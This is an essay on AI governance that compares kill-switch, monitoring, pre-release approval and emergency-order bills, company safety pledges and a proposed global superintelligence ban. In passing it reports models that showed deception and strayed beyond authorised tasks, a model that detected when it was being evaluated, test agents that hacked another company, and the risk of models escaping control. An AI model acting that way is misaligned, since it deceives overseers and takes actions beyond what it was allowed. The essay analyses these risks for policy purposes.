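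Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed threshold therefore gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was written for. Legislators should let officials lower the threshold, but the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have let them only raise it.

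Some members of Congress want to monitor one danger, AI that improves itself. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Without such monitoring, a government that wanted to slow AI development would not know when to start.

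Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their models down. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, no law guarantees that they can. The bill would also require them to report incidents and preserve records of what went wrong. A switch is an inexpensive safeguard against a malfunction, but it works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the model is still running on computers the developer controls.

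Disclosure alone may not prevent a dangerous release, because a company could publish an honest account of a serious danger and still release the model if its own safety plan allowed it.

### Safeguards tied to tests

Many AI companies have promised to add safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them agreed to set thresholds for severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company chooses which harms call for precautions, and common choices include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

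In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its testers could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. This is close to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, since the company did not treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. The safeguards were mainly filters on dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. A company can relax such measures if later tests are reassuring.

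OpenAI went further in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned.

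That is a small sacrifice to avoid a possibly deceptive model, but a company can only act on what its tests reveal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs that the successor could detect when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Companies can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do this on its own. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against a major state's spies. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried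 on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, regular risk reports and separate recommendations for the whole industry.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that without clear thresholds, danger might build up without any single moment that sets off an alarm. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision among its reasons. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, also reported the complaint that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it.

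Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is serious, because a pause by one company can make the world more dangerous if its lead is small and no rival also pauses. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive and rivals are carrying on, and that is also when the company has the most reason to withdraw it. Other companies and governments therefore can't rely on the promise unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

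### Emergency orders

Governments can enforce restraint by letting officials stop a particular model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how the July version of the bill would have done this. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that was present or impending. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

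The harm condition was 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as a 50-death incident, but the July version required the same evidence that harm was imminent in both cases. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control within a year and killing everyone. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, far worse than that of a near-certain cyberattack that injures 60 people. Yet the developer's lawyers could argue that a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening is not impending.

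The July version also included a cost-benefit test. Independent evaluators would assess whether a developer had reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. Even a very small extinction risk could fail the test. If each life is worth $10 million and only people alive today count, a model that brings $100 billion in benefits fails when its extinction risk is above about one in 800,000. Evaluators have no way to measure a risk that small, so they would have to rely on judgement.

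Anthropic circulated a draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, officials could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim objected that the draft arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

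The requirement of imminence protects companies from officials who act on a hunch, but it works poorly for dangers that become visible only when it is too late to stop them. Emergency powers are useful as a last resort, though a government with no other safeguards depends on seeing the danger in time.

### Proof of safety before release

The strictest measure short of a ban is to keep a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough. Medicines are already regulated this way. The United States has moved towards the same arrangement for AI without passing a law. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only, and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at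 the Frontier* objects that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria.

A secret standard is a bad way to practise precaution, however strict it is, because developers cannot know what evidence to collect and the public cannot check whether officials treat similar cases the same way.

In early December, Congress had three proposals before it for government regulation of AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

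| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must show | No binding federal safety standard | Enough to win approval before release | That the model meets government standards |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Mostly the government | The developer | Mostly the developer |

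Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, thinks companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their AI is widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a modest version of the Wingspread statement's reversed burden of proof, and it also leaves open how much proof is enough.

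How much precaution is enough depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that five in every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those but also fails 10 per cent of the safe ones. A regulator using this test would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and approve one dangerous model. That is a good result if the danger is a cyberattack, but if the danger is extinction, approving even one dangerous model is unacceptable, and the regulator would need either a far better test or a second safeguard that did not depend on the test.

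She would also need staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal from OpenAI, points out that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A private assessor also has a motive to please the company that hires it. An earlier bill relied instead on fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who avoided federal testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

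Checks before public release may still come too late. OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test, when no customer was using them. The SAFE AI Act would partly address this problem by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This power resembles the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

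The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If efficiency kept tripling every year, developers could by then build today's models with about a fifth of the computing power.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people soon signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement places the entire burden of proof on those who want to develop superintelligence. It does not specify how large the consensus must be or who would measure it.

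Legislators have started to take up the idea. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, but as of September Congress had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). On 7 December California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). A state moratorium could affect much research because several leading companies are based in California, but they could move that research elsewhere.

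Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in November 2025 to show what a worldwide ban would involve. They think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and apply these limits to new training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
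| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low enough to stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing models. The limits are deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

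The coalition would verify compliance mainly by controlling specialised AI chips, in roughly this order:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find the existing chips, using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Officials track new chips from the few factories able to make them.
3. Owners move any large group of chips to a monitored site. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
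4. Inspectors check whether the chips at each site are running existing models or training new ones.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is 16 chips. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they could reach 10²² in about two weeks, so a small group could secretly do some of the training that is supposed to need approval.

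If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same 16 chips could after three years do in under two months what would take four years today. A ban limited to chips would then soon fail, so Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Self-driving cars and other specialised uses would be exempt.

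They would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, among other possible conditions. This could take decades. It might never happen, because scientists may struggle to agree that a method works on systems nobody is allowed to build. Scher and colleagues reply that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could end a long halt early.

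They would also not wait for the danger to become clearer, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained such a model, governments would have to control everyone who runs it, which is much more intrusive than controlling training. By then there would also be more chips to find, some perhaps in secret state facilities.

A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, by their estimate. The agreement therefore depends on global enforcement, which would start with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Sanctions could pass Steel's consistency test, but an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres probably could not.

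### The dispute over evidence

The International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote under Bengio's leadership, calls the central difficulty an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or harmful. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance so quickly that people are unprotected when the danger arrives. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, except that the gap between too early and too late may be months instead of decades.

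In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued against some researchers' view that policy should wait for better evidence. They pointed out that AI companies control much of the evidence and decide what to publish, and that researchers study easily measured harms more than diffuse or unprecedented ones. They compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation.

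That comparison is fair about the effect of demanding a high standard of evidence, but not necessarily about the motives of those who demand it, many of whom have nothing to sell. The paper's list of 15 goals for regulation is more useful, and many of the goals would produce evidence. They include registering frontier models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. If a government lacks evidence because companies don't have to supply it, that is a good reason to require them to.

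This mostly settles the dispute for disclosure and monitoring, but not for a ban. A government can't justify stopping a technology for decades merely because it wants to know more. It needs evidence of danger or a reason to think the evidence would come too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict development. If people can use AI to find flaws in software, for example, defenders should find and repair them first. If a model could help someone make a virus, companies that sell DNA should screen their orders and health services should prepare for outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands get harder to enforce as training becomes cheaper. Such attempts also leave everyone dependent on a handful of companies, so that one flaw can affect all of society.

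Scher and colleagues support resilience but doubt that it will be enough. Attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. A hospital can recover after temporarily losing its computers, but no recovery is possible if everyone dies. Resilience therefore works best against misuse and gradual damage, and worst against a superintelligence that its developers cannot control.

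Thierer, who favours permissionless innovation, argues that strict control of AI would deprive people of its benefits, including medical ones, and could itself be dangerous. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he warned that the global bodies and surveillance some people propose would concentrate a great deal of power.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their agreement, since it involves tracking researchers and centralising computers. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, because to them the agreement would add surveillance without preventing any real danger.

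The danger of surveillance also depends on whether the research restrictions hold. Inspecting a few hundred data centres poses very little threat to ordinary people's freedom. But if algorithms improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, the coalition would have to monitor homes or give up on preventing such training. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and think it morally undesirable.

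### Which remedies can be undone?

Ideally, a remedy should come early enough to work if the threat is real and be easy to reverse if it is not. Remedies for AI tend to sacrifice one of these advantages for the other.

| Remedy | If the threat is false | If the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and monitoring | Legislators can repeal it, and people have lost little | It may give warning but cannot stop a model |
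| Safeguards tied to tests | The company can relax them within weeks | They work if the tests reveal the danger and the company keeps its promise |
| Emergency orders | Under the July FRONTIER text they expire within 90 days unless renewed | They come too late if the danger gives no warning |
| Approval before release | Some useful models arrive months late | It can prevent a harmful release, but not an escape during training or testing |
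| International ban | People may lose years of benefits | It can work if it starts early and rivals comply |

A government can repeal any of these measures, but it cannot give back what people lost while the measure was in force. This makes a long ban much less reversible than a requirement to report incidents.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be even harder to undo. A company can usually switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published copies. Because of this difference, which also separated the gene drive from the chestnut tree, requiring approval before a company publishes the weights is easier to defend than requiring it before the company offers access through its own website.

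If the first serious warning were a disaster, disclosure alone and emergency orders would both come too late. A ban could also come too late, because governments cannot verify one until they have located the AI chips, which could take a long time. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages. Governments could register chips, train inspectors and agree on what would trigger a halt without yet stopping any research. These preparations would cost little if the fears proved false, but without them a government might be unable to impose a ban when it wanted one.

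Governments that prepare for a ban must still decide when to begin it. Scher and colleagues fear that a small step in capability could produce a system nobody can control. If so, a ban that begins in time will probably begin earlier than necessary. One compromise is a moratorium that ends after a fixed period unless governments renew it. This would limit the losses from a false alarm, but companies could stockpile chips in the meantime and resume the race as soon as the moratorium ended.
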